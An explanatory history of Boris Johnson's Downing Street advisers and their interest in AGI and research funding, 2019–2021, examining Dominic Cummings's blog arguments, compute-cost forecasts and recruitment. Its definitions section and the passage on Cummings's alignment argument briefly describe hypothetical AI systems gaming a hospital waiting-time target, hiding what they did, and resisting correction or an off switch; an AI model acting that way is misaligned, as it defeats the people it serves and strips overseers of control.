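# Downing Street advisers' interest in AGI and frontier science, 2019–2021

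## Who were the advisers, and what could they decide?

Boris Johnson became Prime Minister of the United Kingdom on 24 July 2019. Some of the advisers he brought into Downing Street had interests that are rare among British political staff: how to fund and organise research, how to use data in government and, in the case of Dominic Cummings, the most senior of them, what might happen if somebody built a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Cummings had blogged about the safety of such machines in March 2019. Over the next two years the group hired technical people from outside government and secured a new research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In September 2021, ten months after Cummings left, the government published its ten-year plan for artificial intelligence, the National AI Strategy. Judging whether the advisers had any hand in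 it requires knowing what a Downing Street adviser may and may not do.

### How Number 10 works

A British Prime Minister leads the government but has few legal powers. Parliament has given most legal powers to the ministers in charge of departments, usually called Secretaries of State, and the departments also hold the budgets. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee explained in *The role and status of the Prime Minister's Office* (2021) that Number 10 is formally just a unit of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Jonathan Powell, who had been Tony Blair's chief of staff, told the committee that Number 10 can only persuade the Cabinet ministers who have the powers. A Prime Minister can sack a minister who refuses to cooperate, though this often does the Prime Minister some political harm.

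Permanent civil servants and special advisers both work in Downing Street. The civil servants are politically neutral and stay when the government changes. Special advisers are political appointees, exempt from the rules that civil servants must be appointed on merit and behave impartially. They lose their jobs when their minister leaves office or after a general election. On 15 December 2020 there were 116 special advisers across government, around 50 of whom worked for the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020* (2020). Cummings's official title was Adviser to the Prime Minister. He is usually called "chief adviser", which is not an office with powers attached.

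Some special advisers work in the Policy Unit, which Harold Wilson set up in 1974 to give the Prime Minister policy advice from outside the responsible department. The unit is small, usually with one official and one special adviser for each field, such as health or defence. They follow what the departments are doing and push the Prime Minister's aims.

The Treasury, the finance ministry, sets departments' budgets, so a policy that costs money needs its agreement as well as that of the department responsible. By December 2020 Johnson and his Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, shared a team of seven special advisers. This brought the two offices closer, but the Chancellor still controlled spending.

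Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a special adviser may not authorise public spending, manage any civil servant except another special adviser, or exercise any other legal power of government. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024) does allow advisers to pass on a minister's instructions, ask officials for papers and data, hold meetings about the advice that officials are preparing, and comment on that advice, so long as they do not "suppress or supplant" it. The 2016 edition had the same wording on these points.

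A 1997 order let up to three special advisers in Number 10 manage permanent civil servants, until Gordon Brown revoked it in 2007, according to the Institute for Government. Cummings had no such power. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) wrote that even a Downing Street chief of staff, a title he had refused, cannot hire, fire or formally give orders to a single official. He wrote that a chief of staff makes "requests" or "suggestions", and how much weight these carry depends on how much the Prime Minister seems to be listening to that person.

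James Phillips, a scientist who joined the team in 2020, described how this works in practice in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview after the 2024 election. In the spring of 2020 he wanted the government to accept fast Covid tests that were less sensitive than the laboratory standard. Neither he nor Cummings had the legal authority to spend money on tests. Phillips and his colleagues wrote notes for about three months without success. Cummings then asked him for the whole argument on paper. Phillips wrote twenty pages on a Sunday afternoon, and Cummings called a meeting at which the government's senior scientists agreed with the argument. The Prime Minister's private secretary for health, a civil servant, arranged a letter to Johnson explaining the change, and Phillips and two others briefed Johnson. Instructions went out only after that. The existing testing organisation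 took charge of the work, which Phillips thought was the wrong choice. Nobody had consulted him about it.

Advisers of this sort can have considerable influence. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee complained that some in Number 10 had taken on a "quasi-executive" role. It cited Cummings as an example, pointing to his influence on civil service reform and research funding and noting that he recruited and managed special advisers across government. The extent of his power is harder to establish. In January 2020 the New Statesman described him as having taken control of Downing Street. Cummings told the inquiry that he had more power in 2019 than after the December election, apart from about two months in the spring of 2020, and that in January 2020 he could not even stop Johnson choosing Chris Grayling to chair Parliament's intelligence committee. The magazine was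 judging from outside, while Cummings was writing for an inquiry into failures in which he had been involved and had some reason to understate his role.

Because of the advisers' legal position, someone else signed whatever they achieved. The documents carry that person's name, which makes an adviser's role harder for historians to trace.

### The people and their dates

Dominic Cummings had advised Michael Gove at the Department for Education and later directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union. He arrived in Number 10 on 24 July 2019, the day Johnson took office. He later wrote that, apart from the pandemic, he spent almost all his time on science, technology and data, civil service reform, national security and the country's stagnant productivity. He did not name AI, but the list was brief and he was writing about Covid, so the omission is weak evidence that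 AI was not a priority.

Sources give different dates for Cummings's departure. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then advised on the jobs that former ministers and officials could take, dated it to December 2020 on its page *Cummings, Dominic*. Cummings said that he told Johnson in July 2020 he would leave on 18 December, and that he walked out of Number 10 on Friday 13 November expecting to work until the agreed date, but the arrangement then collapsed. He helped some officials for a few more weeks, but he never spoke to Johnson again after 13 November, and his last text messages to him date from the 15th. On 15 December the Cabinet Office recorded him as "in the process of leaving" and left him off its list of advisers in post. Both dates are right, because his employment contract ran into December after he had stopped doing the job in November. His authority depended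 on access to the Prime Minister, so 13 November 2020 is the date to use when asking what changed after he left.

Ben Warner is a physicist who had moved into data science at Faculty, an AI company his brother co-founded. He worked in Number 10 from 13 December 2019, the day after the general election, to 18 May 2021, according to *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023). The Cabinet Office's *Annual Publication of Relevant Special Adviser Interests* (2021) also has him in post "to May 21", and the list of advisers at 30 June does not include him. His remit was data and technology in general. He wrote that when he arrived, nobody in Number 10 specialised in science, analysis, data or technology, although some officials followed policy in those fields.

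James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had finished his doctorate a few months earlier, started on 15 April 2020. He covered science and technology in the Policy Unit and believes he was the first adviser to do so. He also held a joint post advising a Secretary of State. Research Professional News reported that he served until September 2022 (*James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury 'meddling'*).

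His superior was Munira Mirza, who reported directly to Johnson and headed the Policy Unit from July 2019 until she resigned in February 2022. Both she and Phillips appear on the official list for December 2020 and in the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021), which records who was in post in June 2021.

Patrick Vallance, Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023, was an official with no party role, so he is on none of these lists. His post did not depend on Johnson or Cummings. He ran the Government Office for Science and led the network of departmental chief scientific advisers.

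When the government published its AI strategy in September 2021, then, Mirza, Phillips and Vallance were still there. Cummings and Warner were not.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A single system that could learn to play chess, draft contracts and design experiments, each as well as a good professional, would be an AGI. A program that can only play chess is not one, even if it beats every grandmaster.

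The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend, especially when the system is more capable than they are. For example, a hospital might tell a system to reduce its recorded waiting times, and the system might do so by keeping patients off the waiting list, which meets the target without getting anyone treated sooner. If the system is weak, somebody notices and corrects it. The worry is that a strong enough system could resist correction or hide what it has done.

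An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The Covid-19 pandemic caused many deaths but was not an existential catastrophe, as an engineered virus that killed everyone would be. Some people fear that a badly aligned AGI could cause such a catastrophe.

ARPA is the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the United States founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. It gives individual programme managers money and wide freedom to back research that might fail. ARIA is the British agency based on this model. The favourite example of ARPA's British admirers is the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the Statecraft interview, Phillips said that the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, agreed to about $1 million for it in a twenty-minute conversation. Phillips said the conversation was with Larry Roberts, but in the usual histories it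 was with Robert Taylor, who later recruited Roberts to run the project.

### Who owned AI policy

The Office for AI, rather than any of the five people above, had formal charge of AI policy. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) ran the office jointly. It coordinated AI policy across government and worked on the national strategy. Its officials answered to two Secretaries of State, who in June 2021 were Oliver Dowden at DCMS and Kwasi Kwarteng at BEIS. The AI Council, an independent committee of experts, advised the government and could publish recommendations but had no power to carry them out.

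There were some points of contact with Number 10. Vallance's office was part of BEIS, as was the team responsible for research funding. Before he entered government, Warner had helped write a guide to using AI in the public sector, which the Office for AI published with the Government Digital Service. But an adviser who wanted a sentence about AGI in a government strategy could not insert it on his own authority. He would have had to persuade officials in the Office for AI or their ministers, or get Johnson to do so. For anything that cost money, he would also have needed the Treasury's agreement.

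The main dates are these:

- March 2019: Cummings, then outside government, publishes a blog post that discusses the safety of AGI.
- 24 July 2019: Johnson becomes Prime Minister and Cummings starts work in Number 10.
- 13 December 2019: Warner joins, the day after the Conservatives win the general election.
- 2 January 2020: Cummings blogs an open invitation to data scientists, project managers and "assorted weirdos" to apply for jobs in government.
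- 15 April 2020: Phillips joins.
- 13 November 2020: Cummings leaves.
- January 2021: the AI Council publishes its roadmap.
- February 2021: the government announces ARIA.
- 18 May 2021: Warner leaves.
- 22 September 2021: the government publishes the National AI Strategy.

### The question and the evidence

The order of events doesn't show whether the advisers' interest in AGI and existential risk influenced what the government wrote and did about AI, above all in the strategy of September 2021, or faded once Cummings had left. The strategy came out after his departure, but two of the advisers who had worked with him were still in Number 10.

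Texts from the time, mostly blog posts and press reports, are good evidence of what a person thought or wanted on a given day, because they were written before the outcome was known. They cannot establish that anyone in a department acted on them. Official documents show exactly which words the government adopted, but hardly ever who asked for them.

That leaves later recollections to fill the gap between the two, and they all come from people with a stake in the story. Cummings warned the inquiry that "layers" of later discussion had partly replaced his original memories of 2020. The written record that might check such memories is also incomplete. Warner found that his Number 10 emails from 30 September to 16 November 2020, a period that includes Cummings's last weeks there, were missing, and he understood that Number 10 could not recover them.

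## What did Cummings say about AGI and existential risk?

Cummings made his case for taking AGI seriously on 1 March 2019, while he was out of government, in *On the referendum #31*, part of a blog series about the 2016 referendum (Cummings, 2019). The post covers Pentagon procurement, nuclear accidents, Chinese planning and the safety of machines more capable than people. Much of it is quotation from researchers and journalists, so readers have to pick out his own argument.

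Cummings was open about his lack of expertise in AI. In the reading list at the end of the post, he recommended an essay on AI and national power by Ian Hogarth, an investor who would lead the government's AI taskforce in 2023. He wrote that Hogarth had deep connections to the field, "whereas I am extremely non-expert but interested". Elsewhere in the post, he said that he could not comment on the technical side of one estimate and could not judge between experts who disagreed. He was therefore passing on what he had read and heard on technical questions, while his own contributions concerned management, money and politics.

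Cummings had already expressed worry about catastrophe in a long essay on education and political priorities, which he circulated around the time he left the Department for Education. An academic who summarised the essay on a University of Bath blog described its deeper aim as protecting a "fragile civilisation" from global war, economic cataclysm and conflict over resources. Those are existential threats only in a loose sense, since humanity can recover from most wars and slumps, but by March 2019 he was writing about extinction.

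### Management before machines

Cummings opened the post by claiming that management holds up new technologies more than engineering does. A state, he wrote, can often acquire a machine long before it works out how to organise itself around it. His main example was Project Maven, a Pentagon crash programme to apply AI to drone video, with details taken from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. One drone produced many terabytes of footage a day. Teams of analysts counted cars and people and typed the totals into spreadsheets, and nobody looked at most of the footage.

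In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work, set up a team of six to deal with this. None was an expert in AI or computer science. They brought in companies and academics who normally avoided Pentagon contracts, and had people label more than 150,000 images by hand. They also gave early versions of the software to the analysts, and the developers learned from the analysts' complaints when they had made a mistake. By early December the first algorithms were supporting real missions against ISIS. An ordinary Pentagon purchase takes several years, because one organisation defines what it wants, another develops it and a third puts it to use, each waiting for the one before.

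Cummings put Maven in a longer history. Britain and France had tanks after the First World War, but it was German officers who worked out how best to use them. Under General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb at extraordinary speed, but the Pentagon then pushed him out and had to relearn his methods a decade later for its long-range missiles. NASA adopted the same methods under George Mueller, who ran the Apollo programme, and dropped them when he left. Cummings thought Whitehall had never learned them, though it spent about £250 billion a year on procurement and contracts. He used the same history to argue for a British ARPA, and wrote that these lessons also applied to building a "Manhattan Project for safe AGI" and a high-performance team in Downing Street.

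Maven supports this less strongly than Cummings suggested. The article was admiring and was written within weeks of the first deployment, and commercial AI could already count vehicles in video reasonably well. Management may well be the bottleneck for a job like that, but nobody in 2019 knew how to build an AGI, however well they ran the project. One reader made roughly this objection in the comments, pointing out that the engineers of the Manhattan and Apollo projects knew the underlying principles before they started. Cummings replied to the reader at length, but only about the mathematician John von Neumann, whom the reader had called a monster for urging a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

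### The arms race and what it might cost

Cummings said that companies and countries were already in an AI arms race, in which Europe hardly counted, while people in London were still asking what would happen if one began. He said Britain had let Google buy DeepMind, the London AI company, "for trivial money" without anyone in power understanding what the country was losing. China had published a plan in July 2017 to catch up with the United States by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. He took from Hogarth the idea that a large enough lead might reinforce itself, with the leading country pulling further ahead economically, scientifically and militarily until nobody could catch it.

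The race worried Cummings partly because states might connect AI to systems such as nuclear weapons. American and Russian nuclear missiles stood ready to launch on warning. False alarms had brought the two countries close to war several times, and luck or one person's refusal to act had prevented it. He expected AI to make such crises faster and more confusing.

To get an idea of how big the race could become, he borrowed an estimate. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs (the long computations in which a system learns from data or practice) had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford that. Cummings linked to the analysis without naming its author. The calculation goes like this:

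1. Doubling every 3.5 months means a tenfold increase in computing power about every 0.97 years.
2. Computing power also gets cheaper, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, which offsets some of the growth. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. The largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost roughly $10 million, including the trial experiments before the final run.
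4. The richest possible buyer was the US government. At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 1% of American GDP, which in 2018 would have been $200 billion.
5. Going from $10 million to $200 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 4.3 tenfold steps. At 1.13 years a step that takes 4.9 years, and at 1.39 years a step it takes 6.0.

In the second step, Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correct rate, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The error makes little difference to the conclusion, and Cummings repeated the published figures.

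Cummings changed the emphasis slightly. Carey was working out when the trend would have to stop, and called his figures upper bounds that did not rule out an earlier halt. Cummings wrote in his summary that "we could expect" a $200 billion experiment in five to six years, which reads more like a forecast. He also left out Carey's separate limit for private companies of $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. Carey thought the trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.

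After studying Groves's memoir, Cummings argued that 1% of GDP was the wrong ceiling. In his view, theory, engineering and scarce materials had held back the Manhattan Project, but money never had, and Groves would have got more than 1% if he had needed it. Cummings proposed the American defence budget at the height of the Cold War as a better guide, and put the upper bound at "at least 5-8 times bigger", or $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion. He thought politicians might find even more once they feared AGI as a near-term danger.

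This seems right about Groves, but it has only a modest effect on the timetable. When costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, a ceiling five to eight times higher delays the end of the trend by only nine to fifteen months. Carey had also noted that all American spending on nuclear weapons reached about 4.5% of GDP in the years after the war, so the two were not so far apart. The objection is also awkward for anyone expecting money to produce AGI, because if theory and engineering set the pace in the 1940s, they might do so again. Cummings left this open. He asked what would follow if someone believed that $100 billion of extra hardware would be enough and turned out to be right.

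The $200 billion experiment was forecast for 2023 or 2024, but no known training run has cost close to that much. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million, about one four-hundredth of the forecast amount. A year later, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to track the most expensive run to date. In July 2026 it still put the highest cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Companies seldom publish these costs, so a newer model may well have cost more, but it would have to have cost hundreds of times more to match the forecast.

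The growth rate was much lower than Carey assumed. Epoch AI analysed final training runs and found that their costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or tenfold every 2.6 years. At that rate, costs would take a little over eleven years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, reaching that level around late 2029.

Part of the gap depends on whether preliminary experiments are counted. Carey's $10 million included them, and they now cost far more than the final runs. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing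 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even these totals, which cover many models and experiments, are well below $200 billion.

Cummings's figures look more accurate when compared with spending across the whole AI industry. Epoch AI describes capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year, about the bottom of his raised range. But he had imagined a government paying for a single project in an existential struggle, whereas most of this money comes from companies, is spread over many data centres, and pays for serving customers as well as for research.

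Carey's estimate of computing power has held up better than the one for cost. Cummings repeated one of its milestones, the computation needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, which is about 7 million petaflop/s-days on a middling estimate of the brain's power. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer doing a thousand trillion operations a second.) That comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch's figure for training Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶. Training runs therefore got close to the milestone about seven years after Carey wrote, twice the 3.5 years he had projected. Cummings had also warned that the middling estimate might be a thousand times too low, which remains unresolved.

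### Conflicting timelines and the Legg quotation

Cummings gave both sides of the debate over how soon AGI might arrive. He quoted Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of machine learning, who thought in 2016 that human-level AI might follow within years or decades of an AI as clever as a small animal. He also cited two physicists he knew, whom he considered among the smartest people he had ever spoken to. They expected AGI to need dozens of Nobel-worthy ideas, and thought 50 to 80 years a better bet than 20.

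He did not choose between them but argued from experts' record of prediction, using two examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. Cummings reasoned that if people so close to the work could be so wrong, governments should put more effort into reducing the risks without waiting for the experts to agree.

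The examples make the point well but are perhaps too selective. Both are of experts who were too pessimistic, and one could list as many inventions that experts promised and nobody delivered. Cummings partly conceded this when he reported the physicists' view that enthusiasm for neural networks might end in a plateau, as earlier enthusiasms had. The argument still supports the more modest claim that the date is uncertain, and that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing.

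Cummings's most alarming piece of evidence needs correcting. He reported that Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist, had publicly given a 50% probability of human-level AI by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He then quoted seven words from an interview Legg gave to the website LessWrong in 2011: "I think human extinction will probably occur".

The dates are accurate, though Cummings left out a third, 2018, which Legg had given a 10% chance and which had already passed. The quotation is less accurate. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reproduces the question, which was about the probability of extinction or suffering "as a result of badly done AI". Legg first said that it depended a lot on how one defined things. His next sentence opens with the word "Eventually", which Cummings cut, and goes on to say that technology will likely play a part. Legg then said that extinction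 within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He said he did not know the probability for the shorter period, maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and did not think anyone had a good estimate.

Legg was saying that humanity will probably die out at some point, which most people would accept over a long enough period, and that he had no firm idea whether AI would be the cause soon after it reached human level. The seven words read instead as a forecast that AI will probably wipe people out in the lifetime of many of Cummings's readers, because they leave out "Eventually" and come straight after the dates 2028 and 2050.

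The shortened version overstated how likely Legg thought extinction was, but it wasn't a fabrication. Cummings was right that a founder of the leading British AI company took extinction seriously. Even a 5% chance would be alarming, and Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in the same interview, as NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reports. Cummings also guessed that, given DeepMind's progress in the meantime, Legg's odds for 2028 had not fallen below 50%, but he cited nothing Legg had said since.

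### Open science and the first try

The most interesting argument in Cummings's post, which he left unfinished, is about secrecy. Scientists and governments can keep dangerous research closed, so that only a few approved people see it, or open, so that outsiders can inspect it and find its faults. Cummings first argued for openness. The internet's security protocols are strong because a large community of experts has spent years attacking and repairing them. Systems that rely on secrecy have done worse, because anyone with access can be bribed or fooled. America's nuclear forces were about as closed as an institution can be, and he thought the world had survived their failures by luck.

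Cummings also applied an argument from biology to AGI. George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who work on genetic engineering, wanted to force their own field open. They described current science as a "blind search algorithm" in which small teams work in secret, cannot predict what their work will lead to, and never hear from the people who could have warned them. Cummings assumed that Chinese and Russian spies had already hacked DeepMind and similar companies. If a dangerous breakthrough would leak almost at once anyway, secrecy would hide it from people who might spot the danger but not from those most likely to misuse it.

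Cummings then turned to the alignment problem, where trial and error may not work. Open systems become safe because people find flaws and repair them, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. If a machine is more capable than its makers, they may not have time to make repairs. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with an off switch. Its designers want it to accept having the switch, let people press it, not press it itself, and keep all these attitudes when it rewrites its own program. If they get one of them wrong, the machine may stop them from correcting the mistake. In Yudkowsky's words, "you have to get it right on the first try". Cummings asked whether this meant "we" were "snookered", and wondered whether alignment might be harder than AGI itself, so that only an AGI could solve it.

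The dilemma holds only if both halves are true. The first-try half assumes that a system will become dangerous before its makers have seen and corrected smaller failures in weaker ones, an assumption Cummings took from Yudkowsky without testing it. The openness half treats inspection and release as the same thing, but outsiders can inspect a system for flaws without everybody getting a copy. Earlier in the same post, Cummings had approved of OpenAI's recent decision to withhold the full version of a language model that wrote fluent text. He agreed with a writer who compared releasing it to publishing a security hole before anyone could fix it. He noted in the same paragraph that a resourceful person could probably rebuild the model for about $100,000, so he knew that withholding it would only delay others.

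### Who might reduce the risks

Cummings did not expect normal politics to cope. He wrote that many politicians still didn't understand television after seventy years, even though their careers depended on it. Researchers feared that a public debate full of pictures of the Terminator would lurch from complacency to panic. Technical people overestimated prime ministers and presidents, and assumed that a group of smart, influential people near the top must be working on the most dangerous problems. AI safety had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world".

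Cummings hypothesised that reducing nuclear, biological and AI risks, and the risk of disastrous climate change, would take an alliance of technical people, political "renegades" and the public to surround the insiders. Three things would have to happen at roughly the same time. Powerful people would need different ideas about how to get things done. A new institution with global reach would have to win the world's trust, a job for which he considered the UN "worse than useless". And the public would have to be mobilised, partly by the promise that technology would make them better off. He thought powerful people's ideas would change only if some freakish individual or group emerged, probably in a crisis, or if somebody found a way to change politicians' incentives.

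The text offers little evidence of a plan for Number 10, although Cummings went into government less than five months later. He did not say whether the new institution would inspect laboratories, license them or only advise. He proposed no British law on AGI and no budget for alignment research. He said that he had an idea for a specific project and would write about it separately. His clearest request was for "more resources" to go into thinking about how to minimise the risks of AI, which many different policies would satisfy.

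Cummings thought other dangers were more urgent than AGI. He wrote that AGI could, at worst, destroy everything on Earth and, given time, everywhere else. But he thought humanity might have decades to deal with AGI and climate change, whereas a catastrophe involving weapons of mass destruction could come "tomorrow". A focus on nuclear security and pandemics while in office would therefore not necessarily mean he had lost interest in AGI.

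### What he published from Number 10

Everything above dates from before Cummings took office on 24 July 2019. Nothing he published from Number 10 appears to mention AGI by name. The job advertisement of January 2020 comes closest. In it he quoted Yudkowsky and listed AI among the fields that could improve government, but the advertisement is about hiring and how the state makes decisions. His post before the December 2019 election was about Brexit and a possible second referendum.

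We can infer little from this silence, because advisers write mainly for ministers and he rarely posted once he had the job. Anything he wrote internally about AGI would be in government files.

Johnson spoke publicly about AI on 24 September 2019, two months after taking office, in a speech to the UN General Assembly in New York that was mostly about new technology. He asked whether AI would bring robots that look after old people or "pink-eyed terminators" that travel back in time to kill off humanity. He raised similar questions about synthetic biology, warned that authoritarian states could use data to watch and control their citizens, and called for common global principles to guide the development of emerging technologies. He did not mention AGI or the alignment problem.

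No draft, memo or participant's account on the public record connects the passage to Cummings or any other adviser. The timing and the subjects are reasons to suspect Cummings's influence, since AI, engineered biology and Chinese-style surveillance all appear in his March post. Other details fit him badly. The passage uses the Terminator, an image he had complained about in March, and Johnson was asking UN members to agree on principles, although Cummings had dismissed the UN as useless for this purpose. The comic style was Johnson's own, and he had been a newspaper columnist for decades. Cummings may have encouraged the choice of topic, but Johnson, a speechwriter or an official could equally have arrived at it without him, since killer robots and surveillance were well-known subjects in 2019.

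### The pathogen post

A blog is also difficult to use as evidence because its author can change it. On 4 March 2019, three days after the AGI post, Cummings published another on the risk of secure biological laboratories accidentally causing a pandemic. On 25 May 2020, in the Downing Street garden, he told reporters that he had written the year before about the possible threat of coronaviruses. Reporters and readers compared the post with archived copies and found that the 2019 version had not mentioned coronaviruses. In April 2020, during the pandemic, someone had added a passage on the SARS coronavirus.

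Cummings did warn about pandemics in 2019. The original post was almost entirely about them, and in the AGI post he also called laboratories that work on potential pandemic viruses "extremely dangerous". The edit made a general warning about laboratory accidents look like foresight about coronaviruses, just after one had shut down the country. The live page was dated March 2019, so anyone reading it in May 2020 could not have told from it that the text had been changed.

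The same caution applies to his remarks on AGI, because a passage added after he took office, or after AGI became a fashionable subject, would look just as prescient. An archived copy of *On the referendum #31* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website includes an automatic link back from a later post in the series, which Cummings published in June 2019. The copy therefore dates from June 2019 at the earliest and cannot by itself prove what was on the page on 1 March. In the comments, one reader disputes the comparison between AGI and the Manhattan Project, and two look forward to the project he had promised to describe, so these parts of the argument were there when they wrote. Showing that he had written every sentence before he entered Number 10 would require a copy captured before 24 July 2019, and confirming that he published nothing about AGI while he was there would require dated copies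 from July 2019 to November 2020.

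## Whom did Number 10 recruit, and did they work on AI?

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after the general election, Cummings advertised on his blog for people to work in Downing Street. He wrote that the British state had profound problems in how it made decisions. He argued that there was now a chance to fix them because Brexit required large changes anyway, some people in government were willing to take risks, and a government with a big majority could tolerate short-term unpopularity. He hoped the recruits would make him largely redundant within a year.

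### What the advertisement asked for

Cummings described several kinds of people:

- Mathematicians, physicists and data scientists with outstanding mathematical skills, who could program.
- Software developers who wanted to build tools alongside them.
- Recent economics graduates with very strong maths and an interest in ideas at the edge of the field.
- Project managers with a skill found in one person in 10,000 or fewer.
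- Communications people, including some from film and advertising.
- Policy experts who could argue with the best specialists in the world.
- Very clever young researchers, one of whom would be his assistant for a year and have no "weekday date nights".
- "Super-talented weirdos", for whom his only examples were characters from William Gibson's novels.

The data scientists also had a reading list, which included a comparison of statistical and machine-learning methods in a forecasting competition, a study that used machine learning to predict chaotic systems, and work on how ideas spread through networks. It also included a paper on whether the frequency and severity of wars between states had stayed constant over time. Cummings told economists to look at two articles from the journal *Science*, one on computational rationality (how a mind or machine should reason when thinking takes time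 and effort) and one on AI and economic reasoning. Everyone applying for the data jobs had to watch talks by Bret Victor, a designer of experimental computer interfaces.

Cummings presented AI as a tool. He listed "data science, AI and cognitive technologies" among five areas where he thought government could make huge gains cheaply, and said the new team would use machine learning. He also wanted prediction tournaments, in which forecasters give probabilities for future events and are later scored, and "seeing rooms", where ministers could study live data while making decisions. According to Computer Weekly's *Cummings issues recruitment call for data scientists to reshape Whitehall*, he strongly emphasised knowledge of AI and data science. He did not mention AGI, alignment or the possible dangers of AI, though he had covered all three at length ten months earlier in *On the referendum #31*.

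The one apparent link is the quotation from Yudkowsky at the top of the post. Cummings introduced him as an "AI expert", but the quotation is about staffing. Yudkowsky argued that talented people stay out of government because each knows that one more person will make little difference, and Cummings used this to explain why he wanted to recruit a group. Some readers who worried about AI risk took the quotation as a sign that he would welcome them, and encouraged each other to apply. They could have applied as policy experts or as misfits, but he had no category for AI safety.

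The omission is weaker evidence of his priorities than it looks, because Cummings was recruiting people to change how government worked and said very little about policy of any kind. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complained on his blog, Not Even Wrong, that he could find no specific policy goals in the post, whereas a new government would normally appeal to people's wish to improve the world in some particular way. One of his readers replied that the Conservatives had just published their goals in a manifesto. Cummings did not mention hiring nurses either, though it was one of the party's main promises.

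Other critics doubted that the methods would help. The New Statesman quoted Giles Wilkes, who had worked in Theresa May's Policy Unit, saying that machine learning could not remove the trade-offs in the benefits system. Even with a better forecast of how many people a benefit cut would push into poverty, ministers would still have to decide how many were acceptable. Philip Ball, a science writer who had spent years promoting the use of physics to understand society, was more sympathetic to the ideas but just as critical of the advertisement. In TheArticle's *Dominic Cummings’ job ad*, he wrote that such methods had proved very difficult to apply to real politics, and that he could see no reason why Cummings had chosen these particular papers. One was about early warnings of a sudden change in an experiment with heat and sound. Ball thought its connection to sudden changes in society was "tenuous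 and utterly speculative", and pointed out that nobody had yet got rich by using such signals to predict market crashes.

### Could he hire people this way?

Unions and employment lawyers objected almost immediately. Cummings had asked applicants to write to a Gmail address, said he wanted young people for some of the jobs, and warned that within weeks he would "bin" anyone who didn't fit. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer who prefers younger applicants must be able to justify it. Cummings had also said some recruits might become officials, and departments must fill those posts through open competition.

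The Prime Minister's spokesman replied that the post was only a call for "expressions of interest" and that the civil service would appoint officials under its usual rules. Cummings could still look for special advisers and encourage other people to apply for civil service jobs. A writer in the London Review of Books thought his scope was probably limited to patronage within Number 10.

### The people who came

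Andrew Sabisky, the first recruit to become widely known, was hired as a contractor to work on special projects. He was a "superforecaster", someone who does exceptionally well in prediction tournaments. In February 2020 reporters found comments he had made online several years earlier. In one, posted on Cummings's blog in 2014, he had suggested compulsory long-term contraception from puberty to prevent a permanent underclass. He had also made claims about race and average intelligence. Sabisky resigned on 17 February, blaming "media hysteria". He was known for his work in forecasting, and was at Number 10 too briefly to have had much effect on policy.

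How many others came because of the advertisement is disputed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote in *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) that the advertisement's only tangible result was the hiring and rapid firing of two men with unacceptable views. It named neither, but one was evidently Sabisky, who had resigned rather than being fired. The Bureau also reported, in *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* (2020), that two recruits had left after allegations of racism.

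Phillips, however, told Statecraft that he was one of the people Cummings's advertisement had brought in, and described a "wonderful group" in Number 10, most of whom had no background in politics. Government lists confirm that he was a special adviser when the Bureau was writing, so if he got his job through the advertisement, the Bureau's count of two was too low. It is not entirely clear that he did, because he already knew Cummings a little. Both belonged to a network of people who studied the early ARPA and Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, to find better ways of organising science.

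Ben Warner started work three weeks before the advertisement appeared, so he cannot have come through it. He and Cummings had worked together on the Leave campaign. Sabisky had at least read Cummings's blog for years. The best-known technical recruits therefore already had some connection with Cummings, despite the talk of finding strangers.

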